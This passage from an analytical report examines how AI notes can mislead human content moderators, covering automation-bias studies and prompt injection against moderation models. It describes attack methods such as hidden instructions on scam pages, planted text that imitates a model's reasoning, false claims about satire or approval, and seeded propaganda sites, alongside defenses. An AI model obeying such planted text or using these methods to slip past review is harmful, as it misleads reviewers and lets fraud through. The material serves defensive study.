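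In each setting, 10% of the posts were permitted but carried tags that suggested a violation. Another 10% broke the rules but had some wrong tags. Those tags still pointed to a violation, so a reviewer who trusted them completely would have reached the right verdict. The experiment therefore tested whether bad advice would lead reviewers to remove permitted posts. It never showed them a violating post with advice that it was fine, which is the error a fraudster wants.

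The results do fit the mammography study, in which readers handled the AI's false alarms well. With the tool, they correctly dismissed 39% of the healthy cases it had wrongly marked, compared with 21% unaided. In the Google pilot described earlier, reviewers' precision rose even though the model flagged too much. I expect experienced reviewers to resist a wrong flag much better than a wrong all-clear, because only a flag gives them something specific to examine and reject, though nobody seems to have tested both on the same reviewers.

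No 2026 experiment appears to have repeated the Snapchat study with professional reviewers and a current model. *Power Echoes* (2026) cites earlier research in which reviewers relied too heavily on algorithmic suggestions, so their judgments came to closely match the AI's.

### Fact-checking with a language model

A reviewer who receives a background note often has to judge claims about things outside the post, such as how long a shop has existed. Fact-checking experiments are closer to this task than the hate speech experiments are. In the two experiments below, the wrong answers were the model's own mistakes, not planted ones.

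In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) recruited 80 people online and asked each to judge 20 claims, half of them true. People in an earlier project had written the claims to be hard to check. Participants who saw only the claims were right 59% of the time. Accuracy rose to 74% with a GPT-3.5 explanation and to 73% with ten relevant Wikipedia passages. Reading the explanation took about one minute per claim, compared with two and a half for the passages.

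The average combines two very different results. When the explanation was right, people who saw it were right 87% of the time, compared with 61% for people without help on the same claims. When the explanation was wrong, they were right only 35% of the time, compared with 49% without help and the 50% expected from random guessing.

Explanations therefore raised accuracy by 26 points when they were right and lowered it by 14 when they were wrong. By the break-even calculation in the previous section, they would still raise average accuracy with a much worse model, up to an error rate of about 65%.

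Participants most often caught a wrong explanation because it contradicted itself, for example by calling a claim false and then giving facts that supported it. Newer models contradict themselves less often, so their remaining errors may be harder to spot. Other participants trusted the model because they knew nothing about the topic.

Seeing the source passages did not reliably keep people from following wrong explanations. People who saw the passages and a wrong explanation were right 43% of the time, compared with 54% for those who saw only the passages. Each group had just 16 people, so the exact difference is uncertain. People who saw both spent 2.7 minutes per claim, which suggests that they read the passages and that the explanation still influenced some of them. Si and colleagues also tried showing arguments for both answers, which reduced over-reliance but lost some of the benefit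 of correct explanations.

A larger experiment, *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2023), found no average benefit. The researchers showed 40 political headlines to 2,159 people in the United States, some of whom also saw fact checks by ChatGPT 3.5. The model correctly identified 18 of the 20 false headlines. Of the 20 true ones, it called 4 false and gave uncertain answers about 13.

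When people had to see the model's checks, they did not get significantly better at telling true headlines from false ones. Their belief in true headlines that the model labeled false fell by about 13 percentage points, and their belief in false headlines that it labeled uncertain rose by about 9 points. The second result matters for moderation because it shows that a cautious note can also mislead. A reviewer might take "no evidence of fraud found" as a mild endorsement when the model has only failed to find anything.

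Fact checks written by people improved the same ability by 18 points, so participants did not ignore fact checks in general. But the comparison is imperfect because DeVerna and colleagues told participants when a check came from ChatGPT but did not tell the other group that people had written theirs. Some of the difference may come from distrust of AI, and some from the model's many unsure answers.

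### Wrong ratings in medicine

The most dramatic results come from medicine, where the people tested were experts. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms with the help of suggested ratings. The radiologists believed the suggestions came from an AI system, but the researchers had chosen them. The suggestions were all correct for the first ten mammograms and wrong for twelve of the next forty.

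Inexperienced radiologists chose the right rating for 79.7% of the images when the AI's suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For moderately experienced radiologists, accuracy fell from 81.3% to 24.8%. Very experienced radiologists did better, but their accuracy still fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

These figures don't measure how much harm the wrong advice did. Diagnostic Imaging reports that the study had no comparison with radiologists reading without AI, so some of the images with wrong suggestions might have been hard to read anyway. The drop also includes the lost benefit of correct advice. Chen's study at Nottingham did compare assisted and unaided reading, but it had only ten readers, and they always read unaided first.

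Evidence also comes from outside such staged experiments. *Black Box Warning* describes a study of automated heart readings that wrongly diagnosed atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. Clinicians accepted the wrong diagnosis in a quarter of cases, and in 10% this led to unnecessary drugs. They caught most of the errors, a much better record than that of Dratsch's radiologists, but the errors they missed still harmed patients.

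*The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* describes a randomized trial in which physicians showed significant automation bias in their diagnostic reasoning when a language model was wrong. So the effect occurs when a model helps a trained person reason through a case, as well as with simple ratings or marks on an image.

### People also ignore good advice

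The opposite mistake, rejecting correct advice, is also common. This under-reliance can follow from false alarms, past errors or confidence in one's own judgment. Ibrahim and colleagues describe research on "algorithm aversion", in which people ignore accurate recommendations or avoid the system entirely.

The strongest evidence comes from *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026), which reanalyzed more than 41,000 human decisions from ten datasets, on tasks that included diagnosing skin cancer, spotting deepfakes and judging online reviews. When people's own answer conflicted with the AI's, they adopted its advice only 34% of the time when it was right and rejected it 80% of the time when it was wrong.

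On these figures, stubbornness looks like a bigger problem than deference. Wrong advice also did only modest harm on average. The differences that Berger and colleagues report work out to a gain in accuracy of about 5.5 percentage points from advice when the AI was right, and a loss of about 5.3 when it was wrong. That loss is much smaller than those in the Nottingham and fact-checking studies.

The timing of people's first judgment helps reconcile these results. The 34% and 80% figures describe people whose initial judgment conflicted with the advice, and people tend to stick to an answer they have already reached. A reviewer who opens an item and sees the AI's verdict beside it may not form a separate judgment first, and can then anchor on the AI's verdict instead of their own answer.

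A reviewer's own knowledge probably matters too. In the experiment by Si and colleagues, people who rejected a correct explanation most often relied on what they thought they knew, or guessed. One participant accepted a false claim about Alcatraz because of a half-remembered tour. The same reviewer may therefore wrongly trust the AI on unfamiliar subjects and wrongly overrule it on familiar ones. Telling reviewers to trust the AI less would reduce the first error and increase the second.

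### What makes the effect stronger or weaker

Difficulty clearly matters when it makes an error hard to check. In the emissions experiment by Beck and colleagues, participants caught 82% of the wrong figures with simple slips such as swapped digits, and about 77% of those taken from the wrong year or category. They caught only 31% when spotting the error required understanding the rules of the task. Much of moderation is like this last case, because the words are plainly visible and the hard part is deciding whether a policy covers them.

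*Trusting the Tool* summarizes research finding that explanations can increase over-reliance on AI, but reduce it when checking the AI's answer is easier than doing the task alone. By that standard, a note pointing out one wrong letter in a web address is good assistance, while a note calling a shop reputable is poor assistance because the reviewer would have to investigate the shop to check it.

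Time pressure and fatigue probably make reviewers more likely to follow wrong advice. According to *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety*, people are least likely to catch errors when they are juggling several tasks, are at the end of a shift, and are using a system that has generally been reliable. *Toward fairness in artificial intelligence for medical image analysis* adds repetitive work to the list. All of these conditions are common in review queues.

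However, giving reviewers more time per item will help only if they spend it checking the right things. Beck and colleagues found that participants spent about as long on wrong figures as on right ones, and Si and colleagues found much the same for explanations. People who don't suspect an error have no reason to slow down.

Such suspicion is harder to maintain when violations are rare. In an invented queue of 1,000 items, 100 break a rule, and the AI is wrong on 5% of the violating items and 5% of the permitted ones. It calls 860 items permitted, and only 5 of those verdicts are wrong, so a reviewer sees about 170 correct all-clears for every wrong one. Reviewers who see so few errors easily learn to stop checking. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* notes that the bias is reportedly strongest when a machine advises that a case is normal.

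It is less clear how quickly a good record builds trust. Bengio and colleagues write that early interactions with a system strongly shape later behavior. But Beck and colleagues tested this by making the first three figures either all right or all wrong, and it made no meaningful difference to how people treated the next seven. Three examples may be too few, or participants may have arrived with firm opinions about AI. We can infer little from either explanation about a reviewer who has seen thousands of notes.

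Those opinions seem to matter. In the same experiment, people with a less favorable view of AI were more accurate because they accepted fewer wrong figures, though they also rejected more correct ones. Over half the participants had not taken the attitude survey, and they performed much like those who viewed AI favorably. Hiring only skeptics would be a crude solution, and it might do more harm than good in a queue where the AI is nearly always right.

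Experience helps, but Dratsch's study showed that even experienced radiologists can still follow wrong advice. Long use of AI may also weaken the skill people need to catch its mistakes. Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which clinicians' ability to detect tumors without AI had dropped by 6% three months after AI support was introduced. If reviewers lose skill in the same way, m_0 will rise along with m_w, and a later comparison with unaided review will make the assistance look better than it is.

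The evidence on accountability is mixed, partly because the term can mean different things. Beck and colleagues offered a bonus of £0.75 to the most accurate tenth of participants and saw no meaningful improvement, but a small prize is different from having to answer for a decision. In the flight simulations, being responsible for performance helped, and Dratsch told RSNA, the Radiological Society of North America, that feeling accountable can reduce the bias. For reviewers, much would depend on what their managers measure, because a reviewer judged mainly on speed, or on agreement with the AI, has a reason to accept its advice.

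### From radiologists and online participants to reviewers

None of these groups closely matches professional reviewers. People recruited online have little training in the task, see a few dozen items and risk almost nothing by being wrong. Reviewers know their policies and have seen the common tricks, which should make them better at rejecting bad advice about familiar content. The Snapchat study gives some direct support for this.

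Other differences, however, suggest that reviewers would follow wrong advice more often than the participants did. In many of the experiments, much of the advice was wrong, such as 12 of 40 ratings in Dratsch's study and 4 of 7 figures in Beck's, so participants had far more chances to become suspicious than a reviewer with a reliable system would. In most cases, participants also worked for an hour or less, while reviewers do this all day.

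Mammogram reading resembles content moderation in that it is repetitive expert work in which problems are normally rare. The pace is also similar, since the Nottingham readers took about 25 to 34 seconds per case and Snapchat's reviewers took 18 seconds per post. But 40 of the 60 test cases contained cancer, a far higher share than in ordinary screening. Whether a patient has cancer is also more clear-cut than whether a post is hate speech. Two competent reviewers can disagree about a post, so it may be unclear whether the AI's advice was wrong.

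I would therefore carry over the direction of the effect but not its size. The invented m_w of 50% in the previous section is within the range of these experiments, but no study has measured m_w for professional reviewers who see a violating item with a wrong all-clear. For an open threat in the reviewer's own language, it may be barely higher than in unaided review. It is probably much higher for the tent shop, because the page looks normal, the deciding facts are elsewhere, and the note suggests that they have already been checked.

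## Text planted in the material the AI reads

A note may wrongly clear the tent shop because the model made an ordinary mistake, or because the fraudster wrote part of what the model read. Planted text can reach the reviewer by three routes:

- The model obeys a planted instruction, such as one to approve the page.
- The model repeats a planted claim as background. The claim might be that a post is satire, that a film studio gave permission for a clip, or that the platform has already approved the ad.
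- The model searches the web and retrieves a page that an outsider prepared.

Strictly speaking, prompt injection occurs when the AI obeys a planted instruction. A false claim or a page an attacker has prepared may contain no instructions, so a defense that looks for instructions can miss both.

### Why a model mistakes content for an instruction

A language model has more trouble than a person does telling the material it is judging from the instructions it should follow, because everything reaches it as one run of text. Developers try to keep the sources apart by labeling each stretch of text with a role, such as the operator's instructions, the user's request, the model's own reasoning or outside material. They then train the model to follow instructions in some roles and treat text in the others only as information.

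Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, tested whether models keep track of these labels. They trained simple classifiers to detect, from a model's internal activity, which role it assigned to a passage. The training text was the same under every label, so the classifiers could not rely on differences in wording. They then ran the classifiers on a short conversation about gardening. The average probability that the model took passages of its own reasoning to be its reasoning was 85% with the labels in place, 83% with all the labels removed, and 85% with everything labeled as the user's words. The model was evidently identifying the role from how the text sounded.

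The same kind of measurement predicted whether an attack would work. In 1,000 attempts to make an AI agent leak data, the success rate rose from 2% where the model was least confused about who was speaking to 70% where it was most confused. Much of the planted text's success seems to come from imitating the model's reasoning. When Ye and colleagues reworded the text to make the same argument without the imitation, its success rate fell from 61% to 10%. That test used OpenAI models up to the GPT-5 family, and newer models may be better at tracking where text comes from.

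A model that summarizes email could skip a strange passage, but a moderation model has to read it because it may be the violation. Ordinary posts also often contain commands to share, boycott or ignore something, so a command alone is weak evidence of an attempt to manipulate the model.

### How often people plant instructions, and how often models obey

The scam page that Unit 42 found in December 2025 is the clearest known attempt to fool AI ad review. It advertised "military glasses" with a fake discount and invented customer comments, and it contained 24 separate attempts to make an AI checker approve it. The page's code had labels for the different methods, which looks more like experimenting than using a proven technique.

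Unit 42's report does not confirm that the page got past a deployed checker, though a heading calls this a "bypass". The page is therefore evidence of intent and some effort. In Unit 42's wider data, getting past AI moderation was the third most common aim of planted instructions, at 9.5%. Unit 42 belongs to a company that sells protection against these attacks, so it has some interest in the threat looking serious.

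Google searched much more widely, in Common Crawl, a public archive that adds two to three billion pages in each monthly snapshot. Its team looked for familiar injection phrases, had its Gemini model judge whether each passage was out of place, and then checked the results by hand. Most of what they found was fairly harmless: pranks, requests to add context to AI summaries, attempts to promote a business and attempts to keep AI systems away. A small number were crude attempts to steal data or delete files.

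The malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google gave no absolute numbers, so the increase could be a few sites or many. According to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* (2026), the security company Forcepoint published similar findings in the same week in April, and neither team found sophisticated, coordinated campaigns.

Google's archive leaves out most social media, where much of a review queue comes from. The largest academic count, by Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, has the same gap. They searched 1.2 billion web addresses, added results from two other search services, and confirmed 15,387 planted instructions, 95% of which came from 54 templates. In the main archive, site owners had put about four-fifths of the instructions on their own sites, often to deter AI scrapers.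 Only 220 of 12,075 came from user comments and similar content.

Job applicants may be a better guide to how advertisers will behave because, like advertisers, they benefit when a model approves what they submit. Search Engine Journal's *Prompt Injections Just Proved Something SEO Has Known For 25 Years* reports a 2026 study of 196,682 résumés, about 1% of which contained hidden instructions. If the rate were similar for ads, a platform that reviewed a million ads would receive about 10,000 with hidden instructions.

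Most of these instructions probably fail. Khodayari and colleagues gave pages containing 100 of them to 13 models in four formats and asked for a summary each time. The models followed the planted instruction in 81 of 5,200 runs, or 1.6%. Small models did so in 4.2% of runs and the commercial models in 0.6%. But these instructions came from the web, mostly copied from one another and written for other purposes, and an adversary with money at stake would presumably try harder.

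Cloudflare's *Adversarial deception* (2026) measured how planted text changes a model's verdict, using computer code instead of posts. Cloudflare runs customers' programs on its network and uses AI to look for abuse. In March 2026 it found a script filled with assurances to any AI auditor that the code was harmless. Its researchers then added varying amounts of similar text to 100 scripts they had confirmed as malicious or abusive, and collected verdicts from seven models in 18,400 calls.

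Without planted text, the models detected 67.3% of the scripts on average. They detected 53.3% when planted text made up less than 1% of the file, and 99% when it made up more than a quarter. Cloudflare concludes that a small amount of planted text nudges the model toward a benign verdict, while a large amount reveals the attack.

That may be partly right, but file size could explain much of the pattern. Detection was close to 100% for scripts under 500 kilobytes and only 12% to 18% for those over three megabytes. A given amount of planted text makes up a smaller share of a larger file, so the files with the lowest share of planted text also tend to be the large ones, which the models handled badly anyway.

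As few as 20 planted comments cut one of the cheaper models' detection rate from 90% to 67%, so its misses more than tripled. Small amounts of planted text hardly affected at least one of the stronger models. All the scripts were malicious, so the study can't show whether a model that began treating planted text as a warning sign would also flag harmless scripts that contained it.

There is little direct evidence on moderation. In one test in *GMP* (2026), a content moderation benchmark, DeepSeek-v3.1 performed about as well as usual against direct instructions but was much more vulnerable to another kind of injection. None of these studies had a human review the model's decisions, so they measure how e, the AI's error rate, can rise, but not how many of the errors a reviewer would catch.

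### When the model repeats a false claim

A planted false claim is often more effective than a planted command. In *When the Spec Sheet Lies*, Watson, Bücheler and Richards (2026) had five models produce industrial paperwork, such as safety summaries and customs classifications, from documents with planted text. Some of the text consisted of commands to ignore the model's instructions, and some made false claims, typically by calling a detail wrong and supplying a replacement.

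The most resistant model, one of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet series, never obeyed the commands to ignore its instructions, but it passed on falsified facts in 45% of trials. GPT-4o obeyed the commands in 30% of trials and passed on falsified facts in 100%. The other three models were small and did badly on nearly everything.

The exact rates wouldn't carry over to an ad queue, because in some trials the researchers put the planted text in the prompt itself, which an advertiser normally can't do. Across all types of attack, text planted in the document succeeded 57% of the time, compared with 73% for text added to the prompt. Falsified facts were still the most successful type in both cases.

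This is probably because the model's job is to pass on facts. A well-trained model can detect that a command to approve the ad conflicts with the platform's instructions. But a statement that the shop has traded since 2009 doesn't conflict with anything, and a good summary of the page would include it.

False claims about a post's status are particularly hard to handle, because the same claims can change the decision when they are true. Many policies treat satire differently from a sincere statement, and a clip used with permission differently from a stolen one, so the model can't simply discard such claims as manipulation. A platform can check a supposed earlier approval in its own records, without asking the model. To confirm permission, it may need documents from the owner. A reviewer can often judge from the post whether it is satire, provided they haven't already accepted the note's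 answer.

The false reviewers' notes that Lu and colleagues tested lowered accuracy more when they included a plausible excuse. On one dataset, GPT-5.1's accuracy fell from 84% to 81% when the note merely asserted the wrong answer, and to 71% when the note gave a reason specific to the post, such as humor or quotation. When the note also misstated the line between hateful and acceptable content, accuracy fell to 63%. Gemini 2.5's accuracy fell from 85% to 44% with the note that affected it most.

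For most of the models, false notes were more effective at getting harmless posts flagged as hateful than at getting hateful posts cleared. The combined note reduced accuracy on the second dataset by an average of 70% for harmless posts and 23% for hateful ones, relative to the starting accuracy. Such notes should therefore be more useful to a malicious business trying to get an honest rival's posts flagged than to a fraudster trying to avoid detection. A neutral request to reconsider did not restore the original verdicts, so a platform that discovers a false note should restart the review without it.

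Explanations from people who report a post or appeal a decision could have the same effect if the model can't tell an interested party's argument from a colleague's finding. Work by Ye and colleagues suggests that it may judge partly by tone.

### Why the reviewer may not notice

The model can read parts of an item that the reviewer's screen doesn't show. Howard (2026), in *The Attack That Arrived as a Footnote*, demonstrated this with an algebra quiz of five ordinary questions. One version also contained a sixth problem that software could extract but that wasn't visible on the page. Two AI assistants, Claude and Codex, noticed something odd about the document but still solved all six problems correctly. Someone looking only at the page would not have known where the sixth answer came from.

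A reviewer who opens an ad sees roughly what a customer would see. The model may also receive the linked page's code and information meant only for other software. Khodayari and colleagues found that 87% of the planted instructions in their collection were not visible to a person viewing the page, and about 70% were in places a browser never displays. Unit 42 found a much larger share in plain view, almost 38%, but people overlook some of those too.

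The format in which the model receives the page makes a considerable difference. Khodayari and colleagues compared four.

| What the models received | Followed the planted instruction | Gave no usable answer |
|---|---|---|
| Plain text extracted from the page | 3.9% | 0.7% |
| Structured snapshot of the page as displayed | 1.1% | 3.5% |
| The page's full code | 1.1% | 20.3% |
| The server's complete response | 0.2% | 25.8% |

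Plain text is convenient and takes little compute to process, but the conversion removes the clues that a passage was hidden, so an instruction that no visitor could see looks like any other sentence. The full code keeps those clues, but it is often too long for the model, so some of the apparent resistance to planted instructions is just failure to answer. The structured snapshot looks like the best compromise of the four formats.

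People may pass on the effect of planted text even when it is visible. Infostart's *Rejtett parancsokkal is vezérelhető a mesterséges intelligencia, és súlyosak a következmények* (2026) describes a history professor who hid a request in an online exam question about the industrial revolution, asking any AI that read the question to include something irrelevant about Madagascar. Of 35 students, 32 handed in answers that included it. The trap was not a controlled experiment, and students rushing an exam are not professional reviewers. Still, the students could have spotted the irrelevant material by reading their own answers, whereas a note that calls a shop reputable contains nothing so obviously out of place.

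Courts have begun to face the same problem. Techdirt quotes Scott Schlegel, a Louisiana judge, warning that invisible instructions in a legal brief could slant the AI summary a judge relies on. Search Engine Journal reports that in July 2026 a man suing a medical practice in Connecticut filed a motion with a hidden message asking any AI to agree with him. The court sanctioned him. A scam advertiser who gets caught is harder to punish than a named party in a lawsuit, because the advertiser may open another account.

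### Prepared pages and the Pravda dispute

The best-studied example of dubious web pages appearing in a model's answers is the Pravda network, a large group of Moscow-based websites that republish pro-Russian propaganda and have no connection to the newspaper Pravda. Researchers disagree about whether the network manipulates chatbots or only appears in their answers when no better source exists.

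The case for manipulation rests largely on an audit by NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation. Sadeghi and Blachez (2025), in *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools*, reported that ten leading chatbots repeated a Moscow-based news network's false claims 33% of the time. The audit used 15 false stories that the network had spread since 2022, according to The Decoder. On this view, the network publishes in bulk so that models will absorb its claims in training or find them in a search, a tactic critics call "LLM grooming". The researchers who coined the term are more cautious about motive, writing of a "potential intent" in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Russian networks flood the Internet with propaganda, aiming to corrupt AI chatbots*.

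*LLMs grooming or data voids?*, published in the Harvard Kennedy School's Misinformation Review in 2025, reached a different conclusion. Its researchers, working from Manchester and Bern, asked four chatbots 13 questions repeatedly and collected 416 answers. Only 5% supported a false claim, and 8% referred to a Pravda site. The researchers also criticized NewsGuard for not publishing its full set of questions, for using obscure ones, and for counting answers that had flagged a claim as disinformation. An informal check described by the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2025) found no Pravda sources.

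All 34 references to Pravda sites came in response to narrow questions about details that reputable outlets had not covered, a gap the researchers call a data void. They attribute the citations more to this shortage of good information than to successful manipulation.

The study is small and took place on a single day in April 2025, with models that their makers have since replaced. Its argument also doesn't rule out manipulation. A network that publishes claims nobody else has covered both fills a gap and manipulates the result, and the researchers note that people can create data voids artificially. Lawfare takes a middle position, attributing some failures to stories that spread widely and entered search results, and others to deliberate attempts to corrupt the models. The low average seems well supported for familiar claims. Neither study can establish what the network's operators intended,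 but a platform can see where its notes are weak without knowing that.

The AI is most vulnerable to planted text on narrow questions, and a reviewer's questions are usually narrow. They concern a shop that opened three weeks ago, a rumor about a local election, or an allegation against someone who isn't famous. Ten of the 13 questions in the Harvard study were narrow, and about 11% of the answers to those cited a Pravda site. The tent shop may have no reputable coverage, in which case the fraudster wouldn't need a propaganda network, because a few favorable pages could be everything the search returns.

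The two explanations suggest different remedies. If the main problem is manipulation, a platform should identify hostile networks, block them, and keep watching for new sites. If it is missing coverage, blocking helps less, because another unreliable page will take the blocked one's place. The model then has to be able to report that it found no reliable source, and the platform has to accept empty notes.

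The wording of the note matters under both explanations. Of the 30 answers that cited Pravda without supporting its claims, a third presented the sites as one side of "conflicting reports". A reviewer reading that would think there was a real dispute. In the headline experiment by DeVerna and colleagues, a statement of uncertainty alone made people believe false headlines more.

### Marking text and training models to rank it

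No defense on the model's input comes close to stopping every attack. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) adapted their attacks to each of 12 published defenses and defeated them all, most with a success rate above 90%.

The easiest defense is to mark where outside material begins and ends and tell the model not to follow instructions in it. A related method repeats the platform's instructions after the material. These methods held the attack success rate to as little as 1% on a standard, fixed set of attacks, but it rose above 95% against attacks adapted to them. Marking is still worth doing, since it takes almost no effort and stops the copied instructions that make up most of the planted text people have found on the web. Lu and colleagues found that defensive instructions also reduced the effect of false reviewer notes but did not eliminate it.

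Developers can also train the model to rank instructions by source, so that the platform's instructions outrank any in a post. This has probably helped a lot. In a test by Ye and colleagues, where a web page told an AI agent to leak a file, ordinary injections worked at most 2% of the time on all but one of the models. But when the planted text also imitated the model's own reasoning, the success rate rose to between 56% and 70%. Ye and colleagues conclude that the models had learned to recognize familiar attacks more than to identify where text came from.

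Neither method does much about false claims. A model can correctly identify "family business since 2009" as text from the advertiser's page and still include it in the note. Ranking instructions determines whose instructions the model should follow, but the reviewer also needs to know which sources the note's claims came from.

### Separating reading from deciding

A more thorough approach is to limit what a fooled model can do. David C recommends using ordinary software to constrain the system, and points to designs of this kind that researchers at Google and ETH Zurich published in 2025. In review, one model could read the ad and the page and fill in a fixed form with the price, the address and the founding date the shop claims. The form would have no field for a planted order to approve the ad. A second model, which never sees the page, would write the note from the form and the platform's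 own records.

Some evidence supports putting the limit outside the model. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine arrangements with more than 20,000 attacks designed to extract secrets. Every arrangement that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. The one that held used ordinary program code to inspect the model's answer before releasing it, and it leaked no secrets in 15,000 attacks.

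That result slightly overstates how well the approach works, because a program can recognize a secret it already knows but can't recognize a wrong verdict in the same way. It can check that the founding date is a date, but not that it is true. A form also leaves out tone, irony and context, which often decide a hate speech case, and adding a free-text field for "anything else" would let planted text back in. Separation therefore suits ads and account checks better than arguments between users.

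The program that receives the AI's answer also has to enforce the limit by rejecting anything that doesn't fit the required format, because a prompt can only request that format. Watson and colleagues told their models to use a format that forbade extra fields, yet planted text made them break it in 61% to 71% of trials, depending on the task. The program also needs a rule for answers it can't use, since Cloudflare found that some strong models returned garbled text or refusals when a file contained a very large amount of planted text. Sending such an item to a moderator working without the AI is safer than letting it pass by default.

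### Detecting injections

A detector looks for planted instructions before the model reads the item, or at the same time. The simplest kind searches for known phrases. It is fast enough for billions of pages, but Khodayari and colleagues had to discard about half of their 31,206 matches because the text merely discussed injections, as tutorials and news stories do. Google had the same problem. David C adds that attackers can rephrase an instruction in endless ways, so a list of phrases will always be incomplete.

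A language model can judge context better, but it may notice an injection and still follow it. In the summarizing test, the commercial models pointed out the planted text unprompted in 25% of runs, compared with 5% for small models. In six runs, a model identified the instruction and followed it anyway. A detector should therefore be able to stop the process rather than add a warning that the same model may ignore.

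*Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) argues that a detector that scores 10% better on a fixed benchmark is typically no harder to evade for an attacker who adapts to it. It suggests using signals that an attacker can't easily change, such as where a passage came from or whether different models give different results for it.

False alarms are manageable if the response is mild. Suppose 1% of 100,000 ads contain planted instructions, and a detector catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 2% of the rest (these figures are invented). It raises 2,880 alarms, of which 900 are real. Rejecting every flagged ad would be unfair to the 1,980 honest advertisers. A much milder response would be to withhold the AI's notes on the flagged ads and have reviewers judge them unaided, which would affect less than 3% of the queue. The platform would still have to watch for people who trigger the detector on purpose,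 either to flood reviewers or to get a rival's page flagged by posting a comment on it.

Some attacks contain no commands for such a detector to find. IT Brew's *Threat actors tailor prompt-injection tricks* describes phishing emails padded with long stretches of harmless text hidden from the recipient, apparently to make an AI filter judge the whole message harmless. The security researchers who found the emails had not seen the trick work. A false statement about satire or permission also contains no commands, so it looks like any other sentence to a detector.

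### Limiting the sources

For background notes, a platform can restrict the search to sources it has vetted. The Harvard study did not test such a restriction, but it suggests that the way a system finds and selects sources can make a large difference. Four chatbots received the same questions, and almost all the references to Pravda sites came from one, Microsoft's Copilot.

Vetted sources can also contain planted material. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) found links to the network in Wikipedia articles and in Community Notes, which X users write to add context to one another's posts. A model limited to Wikipedia could therefore pick up a Pravda claim that appears to come from a reputable source. Tracing each citation to its origin would catch some of these cases but would add work to each note.

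Watson and colleagues recommend checking facts against several sources, but this helps only if the sources are independent. A network with many sites can publish the same text on five pages, and a model that counts matching pages will treat them as confirmation.

A strict list also helps little with the narrow questions that reviewers most need answered, because no newspaper will have covered the tent shop. Useful information is more likely to come from records that the fraudster can't edit, such as the date someone registered the web address and the date the account began to advertise. A note based on those records would be shorter and duller than one based on a web search, but much harder to fake.

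### Showing the reviewer what the model read

If a reviewer can't see the text that shaped a note, the platform can show them everything the model received and highlight the passages hidden from ordinary visitors. Such a passage is often a useful clue, because an honest tent shop has little reason to address an ad checker in text that its customers can't see.

Nobody appears to have tested this with reviewers, and there are reasons to expect only a modest effect. In the experiment by Si and colleagues, people who had the source passages in front of them still followed wrong explanations. A page's full text can also be very long, and a reviewer with less than half a minute per item won't read it, so the display has to show mainly the differences between what the model read and what appears on screen. It should also name the source of each claim in the note, so the reviewer can see at once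 that "established family retailer" came from the retailer.

A platform could instead give the model only what the reviewer sees. Cloudflare similarly recommends stripping the comments from code before a model examines it, which is safe because comments don't affect what a program does. Posts and ads have few parts that a platform can discard so confidently. A scam page, for example, may behave differently for customers than for a reviewer, and the evidence is often in code that the screen doesn't show. A separate program can look for that evidence and report what it finds without passing the fraudster's words to the model that writes the note.

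## Persuasive explanations and AI-written notes

A note about the tent shop can also mislead a reviewer when nobody has tampered with the model's input. If the model wrongly classifies the shop as genuine, its explanation will usually be as clear and orderly as its explanations of correct verdicts, and a reviewer who finds it sensible approves the ad.

Explanations help reviewers catch mistakes only if the explanations of wrong verdicts look different from those of right ones. Suppose, with invented figures, that an AI is wrong about 5% of items and writes a visibly clumsy explanation for half of its wrong verdicts and 5% of its right ones. A verdict with a clumsy explanation then has a 34% chance of being wrong, which is a good reason for the reviewer to open the page. If the AI learns to write equally well in both cases, the clumsy explanations disappear and every item carries the same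 5% risk. The AI makes no more mistakes than before, but reviewers have lost a cue. In the fact-checking experiment by Si and colleagues, people relied on this kind of cue, since they most often caught wrong explanations that contradicted themselves.

### Trust in wrong answers

Fan and colleagues measured how much people trust wrong answers that come with good explanations. They recruited 205 people from a US university and an online marketplace for small tasks. Each person saw 40 exam questions, each with an AI's answer and explanation. The answer was right for 10 questions and wrong for 30. Participants rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 7 and gave the main reason for their rating, such as the explanation or their own knowledge.

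The researchers had a language model write the explanations and varied four features: the kind of reasoning (such as an analogy or a series of steps), the evidence (citations and statistics, equations, or neither), the tone (neutral, flattering or sympathetic) and the format (plain text or visual emphasis). Another model rated how trustworthy each explanation seemed, and the researchers dropped the lowest-rated ones, as a real attacker probably would.

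To score an attack, Fan and colleagues define a trust gap:

ΔT = (mean trust in wrong answers with adversarial explanations) − (mean trust in right answers with honest explanations)

The gap is well below zero if people notice the errors, near zero if they trust wrong answers as much as right ones, and positive if they trust wrong answers more.

Participants named the explanation as their main reason in about 65% of cases, whether the answer was right or wrong. In those cases, mean trust was 4.53 for wrong answers and 4.59 for right ones, a difference small enough to be chance. Results were very different for other groups of judgments.

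| Judgments | Mean trust, wrong answers | Mean trust, right answers |
|---|---|---|
| Relied on the explanation | 4.53 | 4.59 |
| Relied on own knowledge | 4.47 | 5.76 |
| Easy questions | 3.69 | 4.98 |
| Hard questions | 4.73 | about 4.5 |
| Biology, medicine and health | 5.10 | 4.76 |
| Social science and law | 3.92 | 5.04 |

People who relied on their own knowledge trusted right answers much more than wrong ones, but they made only about a fifth of the judgments of wrong answers. Difficulty mattered just as much. Participants were clearly suspicious of wrong answers on easy questions, but on hard questions they trusted wrong answers slightly more than right ones.

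The near-tie between 4.53 and 4.59 is the study's most striking result, but it is easy to overinterpret. Over all judgments, right answers scored about 0.37 points higher than wrong ones. People who spot an error will often credit their own knowledge, so their judgments aren't counted in the group that relied on the explanation. Those left in it may be mainly people who missed the error.

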